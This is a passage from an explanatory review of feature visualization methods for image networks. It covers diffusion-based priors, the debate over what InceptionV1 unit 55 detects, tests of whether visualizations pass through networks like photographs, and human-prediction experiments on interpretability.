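The team tested this on features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on one layer of the image network DINOv3. They tuned three methods to produce similar average responses on 100 random features: 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer, which optimizes the prompt of a text-to-image model. On two automatic measures of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and 6.8, MACO 0.42 and 4.5, and DiffExplainer 0.33 and 6.7.

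Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most, but the MACO figures may not reflect the actual method. The paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes ascent on pixels, so the baseline may have lacked the fixed magnitudes that define MACO. EnergyDPS also departs from its derivation by dropping the unit's gradient once the response passes a preset cap.

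A diffusion model makes almost any unit's picture look like a photograph, so realism is no longer evidence about the unit. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that a natural-image prior can favour naturalistic pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Offert calls regularization a "pre-interpretation" because it expresses the unit in terms of natural images before anyone looks at the result. He recommends showing many images instead of one, although images made under the same prior share its bias. Fel and colleagues avoid learned priors because they see no way to separate the generator's contribution from the network's. Zhou and colleagues defend natural images as a reference, arguing that people can read them and that the network learned from them. Weak priors avoid much of the ambiguity, but on large modern networks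 they often produce pictures that nobody can read and that therefore can't support claims about what a unit detects.

The formula for q offers a way to settle this for one detail at a time. For two kinds of image A and B, each with a constant response,

log(q(A)/q(B)) = log(p(A)/p(B)) + β(a(A) − a(B))

The first term on the right is the prior's contribution and the second is the unit's. In the tennis example at β = 1, courts outnumber balls nine to one under p but only 1.2 to one under q, so the unit multiplies the odds of a ball by 7.4. If A and B excite the unit equally, the second term is zero and the prior alone determines their relative frequency. This will often be the case when A and B differ only in lighting, background or camera angle.

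A researcher can apply the rule by generating one batch of images with the unit's push switched off and another with it on, then counting how often a detail appears in each. Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images of each kind for one feature and measured the overall distance between the batches, which grew steadily as the average response rose from 6 to 16. Counting hearts, courts or balls in the same images would be more informative about any particular claim.

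Switching to an unrelated prior provides a check. If a second prior showed balls nine times as often as courts, the ratio under q would rise to 66 to one, but the unit's factor would still be 7.4. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 faces. One image-quality score dropped from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other barely changed, but neither measures whether a feature kept its subject. A fair test also needs priors from different sources. VITAL's references, CaffeNet's generator and the main diffusion model all come from ImageNet, as do many of the networks they are used to explain, so agreement among them may reflect the shared photographs.

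Running the same prior on a randomly initialized network shows which parts of a picture don't depend on training and so can't count as evidence of what the network learned. *Feature Accentuation* used a version of this test, and the bird features disappeared. With a diffusion model, the pictures would stay realistic even for a random unit, so the researcher should check whether they still share a subject. With VITAL, a random network would still respond to colour and texture, and matching those responses to 50 photographs of peppers might well produce something green and shiny.

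The activation reached under each prior is easy to report, and a low value is a clear sign that the prior has overridden the unit. A high value is less informative, because very different pictures can excite a feature almost equally, and something other than the feature may determine which one appears. Zhou and colleagues steered EnergyDPS towards a text prompt describing a great white shark as well as towards the feature. As they strengthened the steering towards the prompt, the pictures' agreement with it rose from 4 to 41 and their subjects changed markedly, but the feature's response stayed between 16 and 18.

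The most direct way to test whether shapes in a visualization come from the network or the regularizer is to train the network to detect a known shape. Eitel and colleagues added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain-scan slices, using soft-edged circles for one network and sharp squares for another. Both networks learned to spot the lesions with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then visualized three randomly chosen third-layer channels from each network. One channel from the square-trained network produced nearly square rectangles, and one from the circle-trained network produced a honeycomb of round shapes. None of the regularizers contained squares or circles, so the shapes must have come from the networks. A third network learned to tell men's scans from women's with 92% accuracy, but the researchers could not interpret the visualizations of its deeper layers. A stronger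 prior might have made them look more like brains, but without a known pattern in the training data, nobody could have checked whether the added detail was right.

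## The cat-and-car neuron: how a claim changed with the method

Between 2017 and 2026, researchers gave three different descriptions of one InceptionV1 neuron, unit 55 of the later layer mixed4e. In 2017 they reported that it responds to cats, foxes and cars. By 2020 it had become the standard example of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026 one of the researchers who had made it famous argued that it detects a V shape. Its weights stayed the same throughout, but researchers changed how they made and checked feature visualizations.

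### The diversity term

Nguyen and colleagues had looked for facets by choosing different starting images. The 2017 description came from a different method. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images for the unit together and added a diversity term to the objective, which favored differences between the images. They took the idea from style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

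Style transfer describes an image by its Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer responds in the same places:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ rᵢ(p) · rⱼ(p)

Here rᵢ(p) is the response of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. If channel i responds to fur and channel j to eyes, Gᵢⱼ is large when fur and eyes occur together. The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of every pair of images s and t:

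D = − Σₛ Σₜ≠ₛ (Gₛ · Gₜ) / (‖Gₛ‖ ‖Gₜ‖)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when their dot product is 0. The optimizer changes all the images at once to maximize the sum of their responses plus wD, where w is the weight on the difference term D.

Suppose a layer has only a fur channel and an eye channel, and an image has four positions. If both channels respond with 1 at the first two positions, all four entries of the Gram matrix are 2. Moving both responses to the last two positions leaves the matrix unchanged, so the similarity between the two images is 1. If only the eye responses move, the channels no longer overlap and the similarity falls to 0.71. The term therefore rewards new combinations of textures and parts, but not rearrangements of the same content,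 which are mostly what Bladon and Bent got by changing the random seed.

### From dog heads to fur

The technique worked best on unit 143 of mixed4a, a layer nearer the middle of the network. A single optimized picture had two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dog heads. The diverse set included pictures without eyes and one with upward-curving edges, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture.

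They then checked this against photographs that excite the unit, which were broadly consistent with it. One showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The spoon is better evidence than another dog would be, because a dog-head detector should not respond to it.

If a picture without eyes still excites the unit strongly, the unit doesn't need eyes. A picture with eyes shows less, because the pressure for difference can produce unrelated artifacts. *Feature Visualization* warns of this and gives eyes as its example. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to plain fur and with 9.5 to fur with eyes, and the two kinds of picture have a similarity of 0.7. The sum in D counts each pair twice, so with w = 1, two pictures of plain fur score 20 − 2 = 18. One picture of each kind scores 19.5 − 1.4 = 18.1, so the optimizer adds the eyes even though they weaken the response.

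Editing the eyes out of the finished picture would show this, because the response would rise to 10. Continuing the run with w set to 0 is a less complete check, because it removes eyes that weaken the response but may keep eyes that don't affect it.

The article adds that the differences between pictures may be unnatural. A diverse set for unit 9 of mixed5a showed several types of ball, but did not separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls as a person might want.

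If a diversity term can add content just to make the pictures differ, then pictures that still show the same thing are informative. *Curve detectors* describes neurons whose pictures kept showing curves even with a diversity term, and treats this as strong evidence that the neurons don't respond about equally to different kinds of image. This inference is reasonable for other strong responses that the optimizer can reach, but the method could still miss a weaker response, or one in a basin far from where the optimizer starts.

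### How unit 55 became a textbook example

The diverse set for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described the unit as one of several that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues went further, describing the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called it polysemantic, their term for a neuron that responds to several unrelated inputs. They interpreted the visualization as showing that the neuron responds to a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

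Their practical concern was that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately. They proposed that neurons with several meanings result from superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons so that it can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

Unit 55 then appeared in introductory material. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses the unit's pictures and considers whether the neuron might be responding to a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. It argues that other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should then excite the neuron too, and in experiments on similar neurons they did not. But this rules out only sleekness, and an experimenter who hasn't thought of the right shared property won't know which images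 to look for.

The belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts never rested on unit 55 alone, though unit 55 was its best-known illustration. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three separate lines of work that had noted vision neurons firing on unrelated concepts. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of the language model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. Many researchers responded by training sparse autoencoders to separate the supposed mixtures.

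### The V shape

Nick Cammarata presents the new reading in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He co-authored *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. He writes that he and others misread the best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition.

He gives two reasons why InceptionV1's late layers looked incoherent. The main one is that flaws in the network's design made the later layers "overflow", so neurons there grew to cover too much. The second is that weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse than it was.

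The evidence for the architectural part comes from versions of the network that Cammarata trained with later design improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none when he first studied InceptionV1. Better tools could explain some of that difference, but when he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. This suggests that the mess comes from the network's design and that no choice of step size or regularizer would remove it.

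These figures don't settle what unit 55 detects. The unit belongs to the original network, in a layer two blocks before the last one. The case for the V shape depends on the tools, which 高 (2026) describes in more detail in a Chinese technology press report, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. 高 writes that the old visualizations relied on shortcuts. Because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, a run that only maximized activation would add whiskers and fur, which researchers mistook for the neuron's subject.

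According to 高, Cammarata's team changed the method in two ways. They tuned the regularizer to keep the optimization close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked at the neuron's negative pole, the images that push its response down the most. The positive pole then included pointed fox faces, jets of flame, car fronts and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat. The negative pole had round things such as balls, wheels and round faces.

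Someone who believed that the neuron detects cats and cars would have no reason to expect a fireboat, just as the spoon was unexpected for unit 143. Foxes are another example, since the 2017 description included them but the 2020 one left them out.

Still, V shapes are easy to find once you look for them. A few striking photographs can't show how often V-shaped objects excite the neuron, or how often it responds strongly to something without a V. None of the examples that 高 reports explains the cat legs from 2020. A detector that responds to both fox faces and flames would also have to tolerate an upside-down V, because a fox's face narrows towards the chin and many flames narrow towards the top.

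The negative pole helps to narrow down the description, because many shapes have slanted edges but fewer descriptions explain why round things would have the opposite effect. A researcher has to measure the negative pole before the neuron's cut-off at zero, since later layers receive the same zero for a ball as for anything else below the threshold. It therefore shows what the weights compute, but the network doesn't use it as a second signal.

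The tuned regularizer could itself favour V shapes, and running it on unrelated neurons would show whether it does. Dismissing the whiskers as a shortcut is also premature. If adding whiskers raised the activation, the neuron responds to them in at least some images. Erasing the whiskers from photographs of cats would show whether they matter there too.

### The critics and the reply

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports three objections to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the post gives the public an unrealistic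 picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changes the overall picture of the field.

None of these remarks is about whether unit 55 detects a V. Hilton and Nanda could accept that it does and still object, because we learn little about today's largest models from explaining one neuron in a 2014 image classifier. Potts's objection applies more directly to the V interpretation, because a reinterpretation based on selected pictures is a hypothesis until someone tests it on images that weren't used to form it.

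Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. In the same summary, he says that the news is limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The essay is labeled a "working hypothesis".

He also promised technical results on language models, which followed on November 10. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron examined. In a test of the descriptions, a second model given only the description was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire. The descriptions could also be used to write text that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

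This answers the objection that such descriptions are only hunches better than any picture could, though it concerns different neurons. It also suggests a fair test for unit 55, which is to compare how accurately the descriptions "V shapes" and "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts" predict its response to new photographs.

Tigges and colleagues concede two points that matter for the older dispute: some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and the label can depend on what a researcher counts as a single concept. Cammarata makes the second point about his own rough estimates for another language model, Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained, but the exact shares depend on the threshold for "one thing" and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.

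### Three claims about one neuron

The argument over unit 55 combines three claims that need different evidence: that the neuron responds to both cats and cars, that cats and cars share nothing that could explain this, and that the network stores unrelated concepts together.

Visualizations can support the claim that the neuron responds to both cats and cars, provided each picture activates the neuron strongly when scored without the diversity term. Photographs of cats and cars that activate the neuron confirm the claim. Cammarata doesn't dispute it, since his V shape is meant to explain why both kinds of image activate the neuron.

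No set of visualizations can establish that the two kinds share nothing. A neuron that detects only V shapes might produce the same diverse set. It would respond equally to a V made of fur and a V made of chrome, so even the smallest weight on the diversity term would favour one picture of each. The result would look like a cat and a car, although the fur and chrome had no effect on the neuron's activation. This may not have happened with unit 55, but the possibility means that eyes and whiskers in the pictures were too little evidence to rule out a shared feature.

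Synthetic stimuli can separate the explanations, because the experimenter decides which properties go together. Suppose one unit responds only to the V, another only to the details of a cat or a car, and a mixed unit gets half of its response from each. With responses between 0 and 1, they would behave as follows:

| Image | V unit | Cat-or-car unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face with a pointed outline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
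| Front of a car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V-shaped jets of water | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plain drawn V | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cat's face with a rounded outline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The 2017 pictures covered only the first two rows, which can't distinguish the units. If the fireboat photographs excite unit 55 strongly, that is evidence against the cat-or-car unit, but ruling out the mixed unit would also require comparing the strength of the responses. It would be especially useful to edit a photograph of a cat so that its face becomes round while its eyes, whiskers and fur stay the same.

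Olah and colleagues had already used such tests on curve detectors. They drew curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each neuron fired only near its expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They also rotated photographs and found that as one neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. For unit 55, an experimenter could draw Vs with different opening angles, rotate them 360 degrees, and gradually bend the arms into an arc. A V detector should respond less as the V opens into a straight line or its arms bend into a curve. A strong response to a plain V would be good evidence for Cammarata's reading. No response would be harder to interpret, because line drawings are unlike the photographs the network was trained on, and a neuron in a late layer may need some texture to respond at all.

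Inspecting the weights would show how the neuron computes its response. If it detects a V, its strongest positive weights should come from channels for slanted edges, with opposite slants on the left and right, and channels for round shapes should have negative weights. If it detects cats and cars separately, some strong weights should come from channels for eyes and fur, and others from channels for car parts. The researcher would also have to multiply each weight by its channel's output on photographs of cats and cars, because a large weight contributes nothing when its channel outputs zero. This evidence isn't fully independent of visualizations, because researchers rely partly on the same kind of pictures to decide what the earlier channels detect.

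Superposition, the claim that the network stores unrelated concepts together, implies that a concept is spread over several neurons and that later neurons can recover it from the combination. The evidence for this in *Zoom In* was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

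The optimizer may have contributed to that earlier reading. According to 高, dogs far outnumber cars in the training data, so the visualization runs fell into a basin of dog images and stayed there. After tracing gradients and switching off connections, Cammarata's team instead described the supposed dog neurons as detecting a symmetrical object that faces the camera. The neurons pass this information to later circuits for both dogs and cars.

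Cammarata also tested the effect of a neuron shortage by cutting the early layer mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were reportedly legible but detected broader categories. One covered both curves and rings, for example, in place of ten detectors for different angles. Superposition should have forced unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so this result is evidence against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures. The evidence is weaker if the smaller network lost much accuracy, because the layer may have dropped concepts instead of mixing them.

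Work on language models suggests looking at a neuron's effects as well as its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about who wrote the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", first for the tool John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The equivalent test for unit 55 is to switch it off while the network classifies cats and cars, and trace which later neurons change. If they all use its output as information about shape, the neuron has a single function despite its mixed inputs. If some use it as evidence of fur and others as evidence of car parts, the 2020 description was more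 accurate, even if all the images contain a V.

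## Do visualizations pass through the network as photographs do?

The dispute over unit 55 rests on the assumption that InceptionV1 processes a synthesized picture much as it processes a photograph. If it doesn't, the picture may excite the unit in a way that real images rarely do. Repeating the run with other seeds won't reveal this problem.

Suppose the "cat" output of a small network adds the responses of two earlier channels, one for pointed ears and one for a fine weave of lines. Photographs of cats raise the ear channel to about 5 and the weave channel to 0.1 at most, so on photographs the output depends almost entirely on ears. But if an image full of ears can raise the output to 8 and an image full of weave can raise it to 50, every optimization run will produce weave. The resulting image is stable across seeds and excites the output more than any photograph does, but it doesn't show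 how the network recognizes cats.

Bladon and Bent raise this concern about their own images for regions of visual cortex, which kept the same general content across seeds. They warn that gradient ascent finds patterns more extreme than any in natural images, so conclusions about what a region "really encodes" may depend on quirks of the model. Their runs also all used an unusual input, a still image turned into video, so the streaks in the images for the motion area MT can't show whether the modeled region responds to real movement or only to pictures that imply it.

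### Comparing activations layer by layer

At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Geirhos and colleagues presented a test of whether visualizations pass through the network as photographs do. Photographs of cats share ears, paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units in each layer. A visualization that explains how the network recognizes cats should activate those units too.

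They tested class outputs of an unmodified InceptionV1 because it is known what a class output should detect. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualizations of each with the Lucent library, and recorded the activations in every layer. They did the same for photographs from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out any that the network misclassified. They compared the activations for pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the orders of two lists of values agree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

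Raw correlations are hard to judge, so the test scales them. For a given layer, let s be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, d the average between photographs of different classes, and v the average between a visualization and a photograph of its class. The score is

(v − d) / (s − d)

The score is 1 when visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the visualizations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. With hypothetical values of s = 0.5, d = 0.3 and v = 0.32, the score is 0.1.

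InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 values. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the validation photographs across classes would take about 1,800 years, so they limited the comparison to the ten classes and a sample of the pairs.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that activations from a cat visualization resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from airplane or pizza photographs did. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is unavoidable, because the optimizer raised the class output and must also have raised the activations that drive it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers don't show that the network computed them in the same way.

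Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization could differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. They conclude that these visualizations do not explain how networks process photographs, and recommend using the visualizations to explore hypotheses rather than confirm them.

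A score of 0 still allows considerable overlap, because photographs of different classes also have a lot in common. Small differences have a large effect on the score where s and d are close. The researchers excluded layers where s and d differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer with a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in v still moves the score by 0.5. They also smoothed the curve over seven layers, so the point where it starts to rise is approximate. The band around the published curve shows variation between neighbouring layers, not how much the result would change with ten other classes.

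Part of the mismatch may come from layout. The correlation uses every value in a layer, so it compares each channel separately at each position. ImageNet photographs usually have an object near the middle, while a visualization may scatter ears and eyes over the whole image. A visualization could therefore activate the same channels as a photograph, but in different positions, and score badly. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the mismatch layout explains. Stronger activations can't explain the mismatch by themselves, because the correlation depends only on the order of the values, and multiplying them all by ten doesn't change that order. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, which also ignore such scaling, led to the same conclusion.

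### Could unfamiliar images explain the result?

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they are unlike the training images, a problem called distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. They recomputed s and d from each collection's photographs and kept the old v. If ordinary distribution shift were responsible, s should have dropped sharply and the visualizations' score should have risen.

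Same-class photographs in both collections were still far more alike than visualizations and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that either distribution shift plays no role or visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

This control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas v compares a synthetic picture with a familiar photograph. Two NINCO photographs of the same animal may be unfamiliar in the same way, so their activations could agree even if both differ from those of any ImageNet photograph. A closer control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers but the network still classified them correctly, a low score would be weaker evidence against a visualization.

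### Later methods and other networks

The original test covered only one recipe, one network and class outputs, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results. Hidden units such as unit 55 have no class, but a researcher could adapt the test to them by replacing the same-class photographs with those that excite the unit most and using random photographs as the lower baseline.

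*Feature Accentuation* applied the test to pictures that start from photographs, again on InceptionV1 but with Pearson correlation. The researchers took all 1,751 correctly classified validation photographs from 50 random classes. They optimized each one towards its own class for 100 steps, at five strengths of the penalty λ that keeps the picture close to the photograph. They compared each result with the photographs of its class, excluding the one it started from.

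Conventional visualizations did poorly again. With a moderate penalty, the accentuated photographs resembled the class photographs more than the class photographs resembled one another, which the paper calls "super-natural". Without a penalty, the accentuated photographs became more like conventional visualizations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers. The choice of layer for the penalty had only a small effect.

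A picture can score above 1, higher than real photographs, just by exaggerating what the class has in common. Suppose, as a simple model, that the activations from each photograph are the sum of a part common to the class and an unrelated part of its own, both equally strong. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the common part in one of them raises the correlation to 2/√10, or about 0.63. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the picture is more informative than a photograph. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates text descriptions of neurons with generated images, treats very high similarity among synthetic images as a departure from how concepts naturally occur.

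Accentuation also has an advantage when it starts from a photograph of the right class. An unchanged photograph would score about 1 while revealing nothing new, so the score means little without the gain in activation. A harder test would start from images of other classes. For example, *Feature Accentuation* turned an image of an iguana into something bus-like, and the test could show whether the resulting activations match those from photographs of buses.

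Görgün and colleagues found related evidence in a different network, ResNet50. They used t-SNE to map activations in its second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five clusters. Pictures made with Fourier coordinates all landed at a single point away from every photograph, while VITAL's landed in the middle of the right clusters. VITAL's result is partly by design, because the method optimizes its pictures to match the activations from photographs. DeepInversion's pictures also fell into the right clusters, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognize a dog in them, so activations in a late layer can look natural even when the picture doesn't.

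MACO's visualizations were closer to class photographs than its rivals' were, and *Sparks of Explainability* reports that these distances also come from intermediate layers. The distances don't show whether any of the methods passes the test unless they are compared with the same two baselines, one within a class and one between classes.

Passing would still not prove that a visualization is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, although the unit does not detect the cow.

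### Two units with the same extremes

Even if the network processed visualizations exactly like photographs, a unit's highest and lowest responses would not determine its other responses, by the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues.

Imagine a series of images numbered by x from 0 to 1, and two units that both have their lowest response, 0, at x = 0.2 and their highest, 1, at x = 0.8. The "broad" unit's response rises linearly from 0 to 1 between x = 0.2 and x = 0.5, and the "narrow" unit's does so between x = 0.5 and x = 0.8. Both responses are flat everywhere else.

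| Image x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad unit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Image 0.8 is a correct visualization of both units. At x = 0.5, one unit's response is 0 and the other's is 1. Someone who knows only the two extremes has to make the same prediction for both, so the prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. They also can't tell whether the response is closer to the highest or the lowest value. The flat stretches aren't essential, since tilting them very slightly would make 0.2 and 0.8 the only extremes and barely change the responses at 0.5.

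For any given unit, the proof constructs such a pair to match the unit's extremes. Both functions are piecewise linear, and a large enough network can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly, so both are possible units. Training doesn't rule them out either, because each function is optimal for some distribution of training data.

Using more pictures doesn't remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently near them, so the argument extends to sets of top photographs. It should apply equally to optimization runs from many seeds.

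Knowing more about the unit can help, but the knowledge has to be quite specific:

| What is known about the unit besides its extremes | What can be guaranteed about predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| The response consists of straight pieces, or never falls as the inputs rise (or never rises) | No better than guessing the midpoint |
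| The response is convex (it never bends downwards) | The worst error can still be a quarter of the range |
| The response has a known maximum rate of change | Useful only if that rate is small |
| The response is linear in two or more inputs | Exact in some cases, no better than the midpoint in others |
| The response is linear in one input, or constant | Exact |

In the example, both units' responses climb at a rate of 3.3. If the researcher knew that the response could change at a rate of at most 2, they could rule out both units. The response at 0.5 would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a guess of 0.5 would be off by at most 0.1.

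Visualizations can be ambiguous even for linear units with two pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both lowest at the image (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), although at (1, 1) x₁ gives 1 and 1 − x₂ gives 0. A regularizer can help. With a squared penalty and no limits on the pixel values, the two pictures would differ because each would show its unit's weights, (1, 0) for x₁ and (0, −1) for 1 − x₂. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about linear functions in general, but it doesn't carry over to deeper units.

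They also showed that a person with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer match its behaviour on photographs.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem proves that a misleading unit is possible for every visualization, but ordinary training might rarely produce one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that networks learn easily, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They concede that some may be more likely than others, depending on the training data. Estimating these likelihoods would require a detailed theory of which functions training produces, which they leave as an open problem.

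The reply shows that the counterexamples aren't exotic, but it doesn't show that they are common, and how useful the extremes are depends on how common they are. Suppose a researcher knew that a unit was either broad or narrow. Predicting the midpoint between the two curves would give an average error of 0.15 across the series, compared with 0.425 for always guessing 0.5. The error at x = 0.5 would still be 0.5, but the extremes would help with most images. If far steeper responses are also possible, this advantage disappears. One unit might respond only to images very close to 0.8, and another to everything except images very close to 0.2. They would have the same extremes but differ by nearly the full range on almost every image.

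People can use visualizations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs excites a unit more. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with the theorem, because a particular person's guesses can still be right for a particular unit. For every such unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which those guesses are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit a researcher is looking at.

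They also note that the experimenters chose an easy pair of photographs for each unit, one that excited it extremely strongly and one that excited it extremely weakly. In the example, this is like choosing between images 0.1 and 0.9. Both units respond with 0 to the first image and 1 to the second, so the ambiguity at 0.5 does not matter. Success on such pairs suggests that many trained units are reasonably well behaved near their extremes, but it is much weaker evidence about the moderate responses that make up most of a unit's activity.

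### Do straighter paths make units easier to interpret?

The theory suggests that visualizations should be more informative for units with simpler responses. A linear response has the same gradient everywhere, so plain gradient ascent moves in a straight line. To test this prediction, Geirhos and colleagues compared optimization paths, each starting from a photograph, with data on how well people interpreted the same 84 InceptionV1 units. Units whose paths turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36), but straightness over the whole path was unrelated to interpretability (0.02).

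With 84 units, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.53 to −0.16 for the early steps and −0.20 to 0.23 for the whole path. The early correlation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be quite weak. The researchers also looked at many path lengths and found the strongest correlations at the shortest ones, so quoting one of those correlations probably overstates the link.

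The early steps may matter more because they stay close to real photographs, and people in the experiments were predicting responses to photographs. Later steps may produce images unlike any photograph, where the shape of the response matters little for that task. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks to respond more linearly and then measuring whether people find their units easier to interpret. This would test whether linearity makes units easier to interpret or is only correlated with it.

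## What people can predict from a visualization

Someone who knows what a unit detects should be able to look at two new photographs and say which one excites it more. Researchers can therefore test a visualization by showing it to people and scoring their predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation this way:

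utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people often guess right without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. Participants saw nine reference images that excited a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that excited it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel more. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. The references were either synthetic images or photographs, and a control condition had none.

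In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. They were right about half the time with no references, 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

The second experiment covered 80 channels and 23 people, of whom 13 were laypeople. It also varied how many references they saw:

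| References shown | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly exciting image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images | 72% | 91% |

Extra references helped in both conditions, but they helped more with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. In the first experiment, channels that looked especially interpretable in published overviews were slightly, but not significantly, easier than random ones.

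With the same display of nine and nine, accuracy for synthetic images fell from 82% in the first experiment to 72% in the second, while accuracy for photographs hardly changed. Since the method was the same, sampling different channels and people can apparently shift the score by as much as the first experiment's gap between synthetic images and photographs.

Photographs have an advantage here because the images to be judged are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. That is fair, but a photograph of a bird on a branch still doesn't show which of the two caused the response, and synthetic images are supposed to isolate the cause.

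### Covering part of a photograph

The same group, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested this in 2021 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of photographs that strongly excited a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy. In one copy the square was where it reduced the response most, and in the other where it left the response highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. A person who knows that the unit responds to eyes should pick the copy with the eyes visible.

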